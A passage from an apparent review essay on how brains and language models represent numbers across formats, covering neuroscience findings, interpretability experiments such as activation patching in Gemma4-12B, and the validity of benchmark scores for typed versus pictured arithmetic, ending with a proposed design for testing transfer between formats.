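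Piazza and Izard (2009) replied that this argument defined neural coding and abstract representation too shallowly, and that a choice between "abstract" and "non-abstract" was not a useful guide for research. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh defended format-specific codes in *Non-abstract numerical representations in the IPS*. They also discussed whether the brain has several representations of number or one representation that it reaches in several ways.

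Later studies have not settled the matter. Wilkey, Conrad and colleagues (2020), in *Shared Numerosity Representations Across Formats and Tasks Revealed with 7 Tesla fMRI*, scanned 39 people with an unusually powerful scanner and found patterns of brain activity shared across formats. *A shared numerical magnitude representation evidenced by the distance effect* reports electrical brain responses that generalised across digits, number words, dots and fingers, but the dots and fingers were in standard arrangements, which people can recognise much as they recognise a symbol. *Nonsymbolic Numerosity Maps at the Occipitotemporal Cortex Respond to Symbolic Numbers* reports that, in seven people, only one of the brain's several numerosity maps also responded to digits.

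The amount of sharing may also change with age. *Cortical representations of numbers and nonsymbolic quantities expand and segregate in children* found that dots and digits produced overlapping activity in the parietal cortex of five-year-olds, while dots and letters did not. The representations of dots and digits became more separate by age eight. Children may first understand digits through quantities and later develop a more independent code for them.

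### Single neurons

Recordings from single neurons avoid averaging over millions of cells. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes neurons in people, monkeys and crows that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. A neuron tuned to three responds less to two or four, and neurons tuned to larger numbers are less selective, as Weber's law predicts.

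Some of these neurons respond to number differently depending on its format. In a 2006 experiment, Nieder and colleagues showed monkeys items either all at once or one after another. Different parietal neurons responded to the two formats at first, but the responses converged while the monkeys held the number in memory. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity*, a study of 376 neurons in two crows, also found some neurons that responded to number in only one format and others that responded to it in both.

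Diester and Nieder ran the closest test of symbols, training two monkeys for months to associate the digits 1 to 4 with the matching number of dots. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh report that some neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex responded to both digits and dots, but hardly any in the parietal cortex did. Adult humans might differ because they have used digits for years. Still, whether digits and dots share a representation clearly depends on where in the brain researchers record and how long after the stimulus, and in a model it could similarly depend on the layer.

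### Three ways a model's formats could be alike

In Gemma4-12B, an open model from Google, the vector for each token has 3,840 numbers. We can think of this vector as a point in a space with 3,840 dimensions. The point moves when the answer to a problem changes, for example from 52 to 71.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, asked whether it moves in the same way for typed and pictured problems, and considered three possibilities:

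- **Same directions.** Changing 52 to 71 moves the point the same way in both formats.
- **Same geometry, different directions.** The numbers have the same arrangement in both formats, but one arrangement is rotated, like two copies of a map lying at different angles.
- **Same output only.** The internal states resemble each other just because the model is about to write the same digits.

The usual measures of similarity can't distinguish these possibilities. They compare the distances between points, which stay the same when all the points are rotated together, so the first two possibilities get the same score. A high score could also come entirely from the model preparing to output the same digits.

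### Swapping one answer for another

Juan and colleagues therefore used a form of activation patching. They gave Gemma4-12B addition and subtraction problems with numbers and answers from 0 to 99, either as typed text or as a picture of the same digits. They switched off written reasoning and kept only the problems that the model solved in both formats.

Suppose the model is given 17 + 14 in one run and a problem whose answer is 52 in another. The experimenters pause the first run at layer 43 of 48, just before the model starts its answer, and replace a small part of its vector with the same part from the second run. If the model then writes 52 instead of 31, that part of the vector was enough to determine the answer.

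As a formula, the new vector is

h′ = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁),

where h₁ and h₂ are the vectors from the first and second runs, and R contains 22 directions in the space. Rᵀh measures how far a vector extends along each of those directions, which gives 22 coordinates. The bracket is the difference between the two runs in those coordinates, and multiplying by R turns it back into a change in the full vector. Everything outside the 22 directions stays as it was. In an ordinary room, with "up" as the only direction in R, the formula would move the first point to the height of the second without changing its place on the floor plan.

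The researchers found the directions by training R separately for each format and operation, so that the swap produced the second answer as often as possible. They left the model unchanged. On new pairs of problems, the swap produced the complete second answer 83% of the time for typed addition, 86% for typed subtraction, 75% for pictured addition and 69% for pictured subtraction, so the 22 directions control most answers but not all.

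### From typed to pictured problems

Juan and colleagues then used the directions they had learned from typed problems to swap answers between pictured problems, and the reverse. They measured success as

recovery = (borrowed − random) / (own − random),

where each term is the success rate with borrowed directions, random directions or the format's own directions. A recovery of 100% means that the borrowed directions worked as well as the format's own.

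Recovery averaged 53.2% when the format changed but the operation stayed the same, so the directions for typed and pictured problems overlap only partly. When the operation changed but the format stayed the same, recovery was 77.3%. Switching from text to a picture therefore changed the directions more than switching from addition to subtraction did.

The next test was whether a rotation could translate one format into the other. The researchers took the change in coordinates that replaces one answer with another in typed problems, rotated it, multiplied it by a constant and applied it along the directions for pictured problems:

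change in picture ≈ α · Q · change in text.

Q is the rotation and α the constant. The same Q and α had to work for every pair of answers.

| Recovery, % | Text to picture, addition | Text to picture, subtraction | Picture to text, addition | Picture to text, subtraction | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed directions | 30 | 53 | 60 | 69 | 53 |
| Rotation | 53 | 81 | 70 | 83 | 72 |
| Rotation and rescaling | 79 | 98 | 95 | 93 | 91 |
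| Any linear map | 89 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 96 |

Rescaling alone recovered less than 1%, as did a random rotation. A rotation with one scale factor worked almost as well as the most flexible linear map, which can also stretch or skew the arrangement. This supports the second possibility, that the numbers have nearly the same geometry in both formats but lie along different directions.

The scale factors were about 0.65 from text to picture and 1.28 from picture to text. If the match were perfect, each would be the reciprocal of the other, but an imperfect fit shrinks both. After correcting for this shrinkage, changing the answer moves the vector about 70% as far in pictured problems as in typed ones. Juan and colleagues suggest this difference may help explain why borrowing works better from picture to text than from text to picture.

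The rise from 53% to 91% is not entirely a like-for-like comparison, because the translated changes use directions already learned for the second format and the borrowed directions do not. A rotation in 22 dimensions also has 231 adjustable values, so the translation might fit the answers used to build it without capturing anything general about the numbers. The best evidence that it does capture something general is a further test, in which the researchers fitted the translation on 80 of the 100 possible answers and tried it on the other 20.

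### A digit held back for later

That test also addressed the third possibility. Gemma4-12B writes one digit at a time, and its output layer chooses among the ten digits using only nine dimensions of the vector. Juan and colleagues split their 22 directions into nine that affect this choice and 13 that the output layer cannot use.

Removing the directions used for choosing digits made the swap fail almost every time, but the other 13 directions still contained information about the answer. After translation between formats or operations, they identified the correct one of the 20 new answers 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance and 38.3% for 13 random directions that the output layer also cannot use. The similarity between formats therefore doesn't come only from the digit the model is about to write.

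To find out what the 13 directions do, the researchers combined directions from two problems whose answers had the same first digit. For example, they took the nine directions from a problem with the answer 52 and the 13 from a problem with the answer 57. The model wrote the first digit as usual, and the second digit usually matched the answer that supplied the 13 directions. Across these tests, the model wrote that answer in 69% of cases and the other answer in only 4%. In a separate test where the researchers supplied the first digit themselves, the second digit matched the 13 directions 77.6% of the time.

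Gemma4-12B has thus usually computed the second digit before it writes the first, but does not write it until the next step. Juan and colleagues conclude that the model forms an abstract concept of the number and then writes it digit by digit.

The evidence for an abstract concept is weaker than the evidence for a stored answer. The 13 directions don't affect the model's choice of the current digit, but they control the next one, so the shared geometry could still reflect preparation to write the answer. The directions contain more than the last digit, which alone would identify the right one of the 20 answers a little under half the time, because on average nearly two of the other 19 would end in the same digit. But a plan for the whole two-digit answer would also fit the results. A similar arrangement appeared when the model only had to repeat a number such as 43.

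Asking the model for something other than digits would help show whether the 13 directions represent the concept of a number or a plan to write its digits. If the same directions also determined whether the model answered "yes" to "Is the result more than fifty?", they would represent more than the digits of an answer.

Juan and colleagues repeated the main steps with Ministral-3-14B. The swap produced the complete second answer only 30% to 40% of the time, but the directions hidden from the output layer again had a similar geometry in all four conditions. The researchers left multiplication out of the comparison because its representation in Gemma4-12B was more spread out and changed more between layers, so their results may not explain why some models are so much worse at multiplying pictured numbers than typed ones.

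### Pictured digits and sets of objects

Pang and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that models represent visual and textual quantity separately. Part of their evidence was that their small model mostly used different attention heads to count stones and letters. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Pang and colleagues used pictures of objects and the other study used pictures of digits. Once a model has recognised "91 − 39" in a picture, it has the same symbols as in the typed version and can apply the same arithmetic. A board with 52 stones contains no symbol for 52, so the model has to work out the total.

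The studies also measured different things. Attention heads carry out some of the steps that lead to an answer, whereas Juan and colleagues examined the model's internal state near the end of those steps. Different steps can produce similar states. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) looked for the smallest part of a model that could do most of a task, separately for text and images, and found that the parts differed. Its tasks included arithmetic as well as counting, so a model may process pictured calculations differently from typed ones before reaching a similar state.

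Juan and colleagues also kept only problems that the model had solved in both formats, but the hypothesis of separate number spaces is mainly about quantities that a model fails to name. Their results describe formats after a successful conversion and can't show how often or why conversion fails.

The same method could test Pang and colleagues' hypothesis. Researchers could find a rotation between letter counts and stone counts using numbers up to 49, then apply it to a board with 75 stones. If the small model answered 75, its two number spaces would have the same geometry and would only need to be linked. If it didn't, the geometry probably differs for numbers the model has never counted in images.

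### Digits and number words in text models

A typed "7" and a typed "seven" are both text, so any separation between them inside a model comes from notation alone. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied the numbers one to nine in four text-only models. They wrote sentences for different numerical tasks, such as "The number after two is three", and recorded each model's vector for the last number.

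In two-dimensional plots, digits and number words formed separate groups, but the numbers were in much the same order in both. In a version of Qwen2.5 trained on mathematics, odd and even numbers also separated in the same way for both notations. The direction separating odd from even was nearly perpendicular to the direction for size (88.8°), so the model could represent either property with little effect on the other.

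Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern across tasks. The main directions for one task usually accounted for less than 20% of the variation in another, but a linear map could match most tasks closely. After the best rotation and rescaling, the average mismatch between tasks was about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when the researchers shuffled the numbers. The shuffled comparison is important because nine points in a space with many dimensions are easy to fit.

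These results resemble those for Gemma4-12B but are weaker evidence about formats. Most of the measurements compared tasks that used only digits, so the evidence that digits and words are represented similarly comes largely from the plots, which distort distances. Hu and colleagues also didn't change the models' vectors, so it is unknown whether the models use the geometry found in them.

### Traces of decimal notation

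A code for magnitude alone should contain no trace of how people write numbers. Such traces are easy to find in people. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh describe experiments by Nuerk and colleagues in which people picked the larger of two numbers faster for 42 and 57 than for 47 and 62. Both pairs differ by 15 and have almost the same ratio, but 57 has a larger units digit than 42, while 62 has a smaller one than 47. People seem to process the tens and units separately even though the tens alone decide the answer. The effect is smaller with number words.

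Gemma4-12B can also treat tens and units separately. When Juan and colleagues combined answers that differed in both digits, such as 52 and 67, the most common result had the tens digit of one and the units digit of the other, here 57. The similarity to people is limited, because the model writes the digits one after another, while people in Nuerk's experiments saw both digits at once and only had to choose a number.

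In people, response times also jump where the tens digit changes. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for a related effect in six text-only models at the points where numbers gain a digit, between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100. The study compared a purely logarithmic scale with one that adds a fixed distance when two numbers have different lengths:

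distance = |log *x* − log *y*| + 1 if the numbers of digits differ.

The second rule fitted better in all six models, in every middle and later layer that Cacioli analysed. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighbouring numbers. There was no such gap around 15, and any gap around 150 was small.

Splitting numbers into tokens is not the whole cause. Llama-3 has one token each for 9 and 10, yet its internal distances also had a gap between them. The numbers 10 and 100 are also round and especially common in text, which may have added to the effect, but the second rule applies equally to pairs such as 8 and 13.

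Cacioli reports that the effect was 4 to 13 times as large at 100 as at 10, but that comparison is misleading because the logarithmic rule already fitted well around 10, leaving little room for improvement. Around 100, the study used numbers from 70 to 130, whose logarithms differ by at most 0.62. The second rule adds 1 to the distance between numbers on opposite sides of 100, so it places every such pair farther apart than any pair on the same side. This makes the rule almost a division into two groups.

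The gap between 9 and 10 also seems to affect how the models compare numbers. Five of the six favoured one answer more strongly when the two numbers had different numbers of digits, even after Cacioli matched the pairs for logarithmic distance. In Llama-3, pushing the vector along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers changed this preference by 0.62 at layer 5 but only 0.02 at layer 16. The gap was clearest from the middle layers onwards, so the layers where the effect of notation is easiest to see may have little influence on the comparison.

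## What does a score in one format show about ability in another?

Many arithmetic tests rest on the unstated assumption that someone who can multiply typed numbers can also multiply the same numbers on a photographed page, so there is no need to test both.

For adults who went to school, a score in one format is usually a good guide to ability in another. They have read digits in print, in handwriting and on road signs for years, and once they have read "47 × 36" they solve it the same way wherever it appeared. A format they can read but seldom use mostly slows them down, as number words did for Campbell and Fugelsang's students.

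Each model has to be tested in each format, because some lose a lot of accuracy when the format changes and others lose none. In Balter and colleagues' multiplication test, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-VL-235B did about equally well with typed digits, but only Grok did much worse when the numbers were words in a picture.

Whether a score in one format shows ability in another is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly treat benchmark results as capabilities, so a model that scores high on mathematics problems is taken to be good at mathematics. Kearns hopes that combining many benchmarks will help because their separate flaws should average out, but averaging removes only the flaws that differ from one benchmark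 to the next. Ten benchmarks of typed problems can therefore give a precise estimate of how well a model does typed mathematics, but not of how well it does mathematics in other formats.

Psychologists distinguish two ways a test can fail to measure what it is meant to. A typed test of "multiplication" leaves out part of what the word covers, a problem called construct underrepresentation. A test with photographed problems also measures visual perception, so a poor score may have nothing to do with multiplying. This second problem is called construct irrelevance.

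### Success without the ability, and failure with it

People who study animals have made both mistakes. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, recommend the methods of animal research to AI researchers for that reason. Clever Hans is the standard case of crediting an animal with too much. In Voudouris and colleagues' AI example, image-recognition networks named objects about as well as people did, but failed when the pictures were changed in ways too small for a person to see. A model that answers "150" to a picture of 150 dots may likewise have made a rough estimate and rounded it.

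They use dogs as an example of researchers underestimating an animal. An experimenter hides a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and early researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the dogs were watching the container. In several other kinds of test, dogs do seem to know that a hidden object still exists.

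Voudouris and colleagues see the same mistake in claims that language models can't do arithmetic with large numbers. Many of the errors come from how tokenizers split long numbers, and models do much better when researchers reduce this problem.

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a model may assign the highest probability to the right answer even though it can't answer in the required form.

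"Performance" can be used to excuse any failure. If a model fails on pictured problems, one can always say that it has the ability but the pictures kept the model from using it. To test this claim, researchers can name the obstacle and remove it without teaching the model anything. The claim held for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose drop in score on pictured word problems disappeared when it worked from its own transcripts. Improvement after retraining is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned the ability from the thousands of new examples.

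Comparisons with people can also mislead when the conditions are unequal. Human participants often receive instructions and practice trials, as those in Revkin and colleagues' study did, while the model gets a single prompt. A fair comparison would give the model worked examples too, or give people no practice.

A model can also have an ability without using it as people do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level performance, which means being right as often as people, from human-like performance, which includes similar errors and similar uncertainty. Testing whether an ability carries over to a new format measures how often the model is right, so a model could multiply perfectly in all five formats and still not perform in a human-like way.

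A model that answers like people in one experiment won't reliably do so in another, either. *CogGym* (2026) compared models with people on experiments from 100 published papers. Within a single topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro could match the human answers almost perfectly in some experiments and barely at all in others.

### Eighty right in each format

Average scores can hide whether an ability transfers between formats. Suppose a model attempts the same 100 multiplication problems as typed text and as pictures, and gets 80 right each time. The 80 it solves as text may not be the same 80 it solves as pictures.

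If a model solves 80 of 100 problems when they are typed and 80 when they are pictured, it could have solved anywhere from 60 to 80 of them in both formats. At 60, it solves another 20 only when typed and the remaining 20 only when pictured. At 80, it solves the same problems in both formats and misses the other 20 in both.

| Right in both | Right only typed | Right only pictured | Wrong in both | Pictured success after typed success | Pictured success after typed failure |
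|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 97.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 75% | 100% |

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems when they are typed and 80 when they are pictured. If it solves 78 in both formats, solving a typed problem is strong evidence that it will solve the pictured version. If it solves 64 in both, which is the overlap expected by chance (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), a typed success is no evidence of a pictured one, because the model solves 80% of the pictured problems whether or not it solved them in type. If it solves 60 in both, a typed success makes a pictured success slightly less likely.

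One hundred problems are enough to tell these cases apart. If success in one format were unrelated to success in the other, the overlap would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 problems. An overlap of 78 would then be far outside the range expected by chance, and an overlap of 60 would occur less than 1% of the time.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes real data in which gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. When researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, a model's average score typically changed by about 0.7 percentage points, but its scores on individual questions typically moved 6.8 points up or down.

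An overlap of 64 has at least two explanations, though. Different problems may be hard for the model in each format, or it may make random errors on a fifth of all problems in either format. Running the typed test twice would distinguish between these. If the two typed runs also share only 64 successes, the errors are random and don't depend on the format. If they share all 80, the change of format explains the lower overlap.

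Mixed difficulty creates the opposite problem. Suppose the model always solves 50 of the problems and has a 60% chance of solving each of the other 50, independently in each format. Its expected score is again 80 in both formats. The expected overlap is 50 + 50 × 0.36 = 68, so a problem solved in typed form appears to have an 85% chance of being solved as a picture, compared with 80% overall. Yet within each group of problems, success in one format doesn't change the chance of success in the other. Researchers should therefore calculate transfer separately for each size of problem.

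### What does a percentage assume about ability?

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of a capability has already assumed a theory of what that capability is, and ought to state it. The theory behind most percentages is the simplest one in educational testing:

observed score = true score + random error.

If the errors average out to zero, asking more questions brings the percentage closer to its true value. Some other theories treat ability as a hidden quantity that affects each answer, along with the question's difficulty. Others divide ability into separate skills.

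The version with separate skills seems to suit pictured arithmetic, which requires the model both to read the numbers and to calculate. If a problem needs every skill on the list, then

P(correct) = 1 − *s* if the model has all the skills, and *g* if it lacks any,

where *s* is the chance of a slip and *g* the chance of a lucky guess.

Qwen3-VL-8B is hard for this theory to explain. It could read the pictured word problems and solve the typed ones, so it had both skills. To fit its scores, *s* would have to be about 6% for typed problems and 69% for pictured ones, which is not what "slip" normally means. According to Sun and colleagues, the model usually answered without writing out the steps when the problem came as a picture. The list of skills therefore needs a third, writing out the steps in any format, but we would only know to add it after seeing the results.

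The same answers can lead to different conclusions depending on which skills a theory includes. Jo and Wilson applied two skill-based theories to seven open models. Scores for social reasoning were markedly higher under the theory that also included world knowledge, because some of the failures could be attributed to a lack of knowledge. Similarly, when multiplication problems are shown as images, every misread digit counts as a failure to multiply if the theory leaves out reading.

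Jo and Wilson object to borrowing these theories from human testing mainly because models' errors are often systematic. They propose adding terms for the form of the question, the model's settings and the surrounding context to the simple equation. To recover a single "true" ability from the equation, the evaluator has to assume that the effects of form average out to zero over the natural range of variation.

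The right mix of number formats for a test depends on who is using the model. In the multiplication test, Grok 4.20's fitted curves give 76% for typed digits and 54% for pictured ones at the same difficulty. The average would be 65% on a test with equal numbers of each, and about 74% on a test for users who type nine problems out of ten. Each average is correct for the users it was designed for, but readers can't interpret it unless the tester states the mix.

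Some developers would reply that a benchmark is just a quick way to check whether a new version of a model beats the previous one, and needs no theory. Jo and Wilson accept that use but want its assumptions stated. The developers' reply seems fair when the score is used only to compare versions, but much less fair when it is cited in an announcement that a model is good at mathematics.

### When two good results don't combine

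Reynolds is concerned with chains of evidence. Two studies may each support their own conclusion but together fail to support a claim built on both.

A tool can be unreliable even when it combines a sound database with a capable language model. Independent researchers tested two legal research tools that companies had advertised as free of invented material because they drew on trusted databases. The researchers found invented material in responses to more than 17% of queries.

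In arithmetic, a model can score much lower on pictured problems than its reading accuracy and its score on typed problems would predict. Balter and colleagues found that models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every modality. If Grok reads 99% of pictured digits and solves 76% of typed problems, multiplying the two rates predicts that it will solve about 75% of pictured problems, but the figure from its curve is 54%.

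The full calculation shows what went wrong:

P(right | picture) = P(right | read correctly, picture) × P(read correctly | picture) + P(right | misread, picture) × P(misread | picture).

The second product is close to zero, since a model that misreads a number will rarely get the right answer. The first depends on how often the model answers correctly when it has read the picture correctly, which nobody measured. The typed score can stand in for that figure only if the format stops mattering once the model has read the numbers. Working backwards from 54% puts the figure at about 55%, well below the typed score of 76%, unless the model often misreads long numbers and the overall reading rate doesn't show it.

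Reynolds also borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald seen so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but also the odd hypothesis that emeralds are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. A perfect score on typed problems likewise fits both "this model can multiply" and "this model can multiply typed numbers". Correct answers to another thousand typed problems wouldn't distinguish the two claims, but testing the model on a few dozen photographed problems could.

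For a narrow purpose, the simplest solution is to test the intended use directly. A company that wants a model to add up photographed receipts can test it on a sample of its own receipts, with the same model version and settings it plans to use. A good result justifies that use, regardless of how well the model handles typed numbers. But this doesn't help the developer of a general-purpose model, who can't test every use in advance and needs results that help predict performance in untested formats.

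### Which conditions would justify a wider claim?

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply validity theory to that problem. Psychologists developed the theory to justify conclusions from test scores. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's account, a measurement supports a conclusion only together with certain assumptions, and wider conclusions need more assumptions, so a test is not valid or invalid in itself. Three of the steps they describe apply directly to a score on 100 typed multiplication problems.

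| Step | What the tester concludes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would do as well on other typed problems of this kind | The problems were new to the model, chosen at random and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on pictured or spoken problems | Scores stay about the same across formats |
| Conceptualization | It can multiply | The problems and the scoring capture what multiplying involves |

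Extrapolating from one format to another requires that scores stay the same across formats, which is almost the conclusion itself. The only way to find out whether they do is to test several formats. Validity theory therefore can't justify inferring scores on pictured items from scores on typed ones without new data. It does show exactly where data are missing, and it lets researchers make a weaker claim when the strong one fails.

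Their example of such a retreat is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that long served as the main test of image recognition. When researchers used the same method to build a new test set from new pictures, models scored about 11% to 14% lower, but their ranking stayed the same. Although ImageNet scores predicted accuracy elsewhere poorly, they were a good guide to which model was better.

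Rankings are less dependable across number formats. On the word problems that Sun and colleagues used, Qwen3-VL-8B beat InternVL3-8B by 16 points when the problems were typed and lost by 12 when they were pictures. The margin between two models may also change even when their order stays the same. In the multiplication test, Grok led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 46 points with typed digits and by 2 with pictured words.

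Freiesleben and Zezulka also ask when poor results from everybody reveal a real limit. In 2017, researchers invited teams to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, using 15 years of survey data. All 160 submitted models did badly. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best score for school grades was 0.19. These results may reflect limits in the data rather than show that lives are unpredictable. The survey covered only about 4,200 families but recorded nearly 13,000 features, and later interviews revealed influences it had missed, such as one child's strong support from people outside the immediate family.

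The same caution applies to counting. We would need to rule out causes such as low image resolution before treating low scores on Jia and colleagues' crowded photographs as evidence of a limit in vision-language models.

The three papers disagree most about whether a tester needs a theory of the ability being tested. Jo and Wilson want one before the test begins. Reynolds thinks a narrow use can go ahead without one, which seems right for the company with the receipts. Freiesleben and Zezulka would require one for any claim about a general capability, though they admit that nobody yet has a good theory of how language models think, if they do. The disagreement has limited practical effect for number formats, because there are few enough common formats to test directly. Testers can use a paired test to measure how well success carries over from one format to another without first settling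 what multiplication is.

### When a poor format is cheap to repair

A model's low score in its worst format may matter little if there is a simple fix. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 31% of word problems when they were shown as pictures. If 20% of the problems users sent were pictures and the rest were typed, the study's figures imply that the model would solve about 81% overall. That would rise to about 94% if the software first had the model transcribe each picture.

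Other fixes work without redesigning the model. Yuchi and colleagues' small models had trouble with mixed notations, but ordinary training removed most of it. Worked examples in the prompt helped Reddy and colleagues' models with unfamiliar digits. A system with a calculator only has to read the numbers and pass them on.

The paired counts show how much a system could gain by trying both formats. If 78 problems are right in both, 82 are right in at least one, so trying both can add at most two correct answers to the 80 from a single format. If only 60 are right in both, every problem is right in at least one format, and a system that could always tell which answer to trust would score 100%. The smaller overlap looks worse for transfer but leaves more room for improvement. It also makes errors easy to spot, since at least one answer is wrong whenever the two differ.

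But a repair that works for one model can harm another. Working from its own transcripts made GPT-5.2 much worse at the pictured word problems, and numbered tags made GPT-5 mini much worse at counting dots. These repairs were all easy to apply, but nobody could have known which would help without testing them.

Some failures also can't be fixed in the same way. A model can transcribe a picture of "52" before it calculates, but it can't transcribe a picture of 52 dots. Detection software or training may help, as they did for models that learned to write coordinates, though the gains were much smaller on cluttered photographs.

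A model repaired with added prompts, tools or a transcription step is a different system and needs its own score. Testers should report that score separately from the plain model's score in each format. The plain model's scores still matter to anyone who uses it without those additions, including most people who upload a photograph and ask a question about it.

### Right once and right every time

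Almost all the scores discussed so far measure a model's average accuracy. Someone who relies on a model for the same kind of task every day also needs to know whether it will be right consistently. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this with 544 questions that people find easy, in text or with images. The questions come in families of four, made up of an original and three close variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout.

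In one of the published examples, the task is to count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, a number people can take in at a glance, but here they also have to check each mug for steam.

The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five solved every family of questions at least once, so their failures, at least on these questions, were lapses in using an ability they had. This makes the result one of the clearest cases of the gap between competence and performance.

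Part of the fall from 97% to 86% comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). So the lower figure doesn't show that rewording a question makes the models less accurate. To show that, researchers would have to compare results on four variants of a question with results on four tries at the same one.

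Kelly and colleagues also dropped any original question that all five reference models got right on all four tries. The error rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for easy questions in general.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. This agrees with the finding that written reasoning helps little with overlapping shapes of one colour. But the exam doesn't present the same question in different formats, so it can't show whether a model that answers a typed question consistently will also answer the pictured version consistently.

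### A test that would measure transfer

A better test would start with the same problems in every format. Arithmetic problems could be presented as typed digits, typed words, pictured digits, pictured words and speech. For counting, a text version could list the objects shown in the picture. Two hundred problems at each level of difficulty would be reasonable. One failure in 200 would support the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below 3%, but two failures would not, by the method Reynolds uses in a legal example.

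The tester would also need to check whether the model can read each picture or recording, by having it transcribe the numbers in a separate run and noting the result for each problem. This would supply the figure missing from the Grok example, the chance of a right answer when the model can read the picture. Pictures of dots contain nothing to transcribe, so the nearest equivalent is to have the model mark each dot. This would distinguish a model that marks all 52 dots but answers 49 from one that misses three dots.

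The problems should extend well beyond the sizes a model handles easily, because format matters most for moderately difficult problems, and the sizes that are moderately difficult vary from model to model. Large sets of dots should include totals that aren't round numbers.

Testers should use the same reasoning settings in every format and, where the provider allows it, also run the test once with reasoning off, because some models, such as GPT-5 mini, can reliably count far fewer dots without it. The amount of reasoning can still differ between formats under the same settings. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, wrote about 20 times as much for typed problems as for pictured ones. Testers should record how many tokens the model uses on each problem. Jo and Wilson suggest a formula for these counts, adapted from the study of human response times, that separates the work a problem demands from the work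 a model tends to do on every problem.

Running every problem four times in each format would show how much the model's answers vary from run to run. The overlap between a typed run and a pictured run means little until we know the overlap between two typed runs. People should take the same test under the same conditions, with as much practice as the model gets, because they may not score 100%. When Ying and colleagues had 117 people answer questions from nine published benchmarks, the answers matched the official ones only 70% of the time. Those questions concerned matters such as morals and humour, where the official answer is open to dispute, but people also make mistakes when they read handwriting or count.

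Scoring should accept any clear form of the right answer, so that a misplaced comma in the reply doesn't count as an arithmetic error. To show that an ability carries over to new formats, testers should leave one format out while adjusting the prompts. For example, if they develop the prompts on typed and printed numbers and only then try handwriting, a good result on handwriting is evidence of transfer.

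Testers should report at least three figures. The first is the average score, with the mix of formats stated, and the second is the score in the worst format, which matters most to someone whose work depends on that format. The third is transfer, meaning how often the model solves a problem in one format when it has solved the same problem in another. Testers should compare that rate with the rate for problems the model failed in the other format, and with how well two runs in the same format agree. They should also publish the result for every problem, because two averages of 80% don't show how many problems the model solved in both formats.
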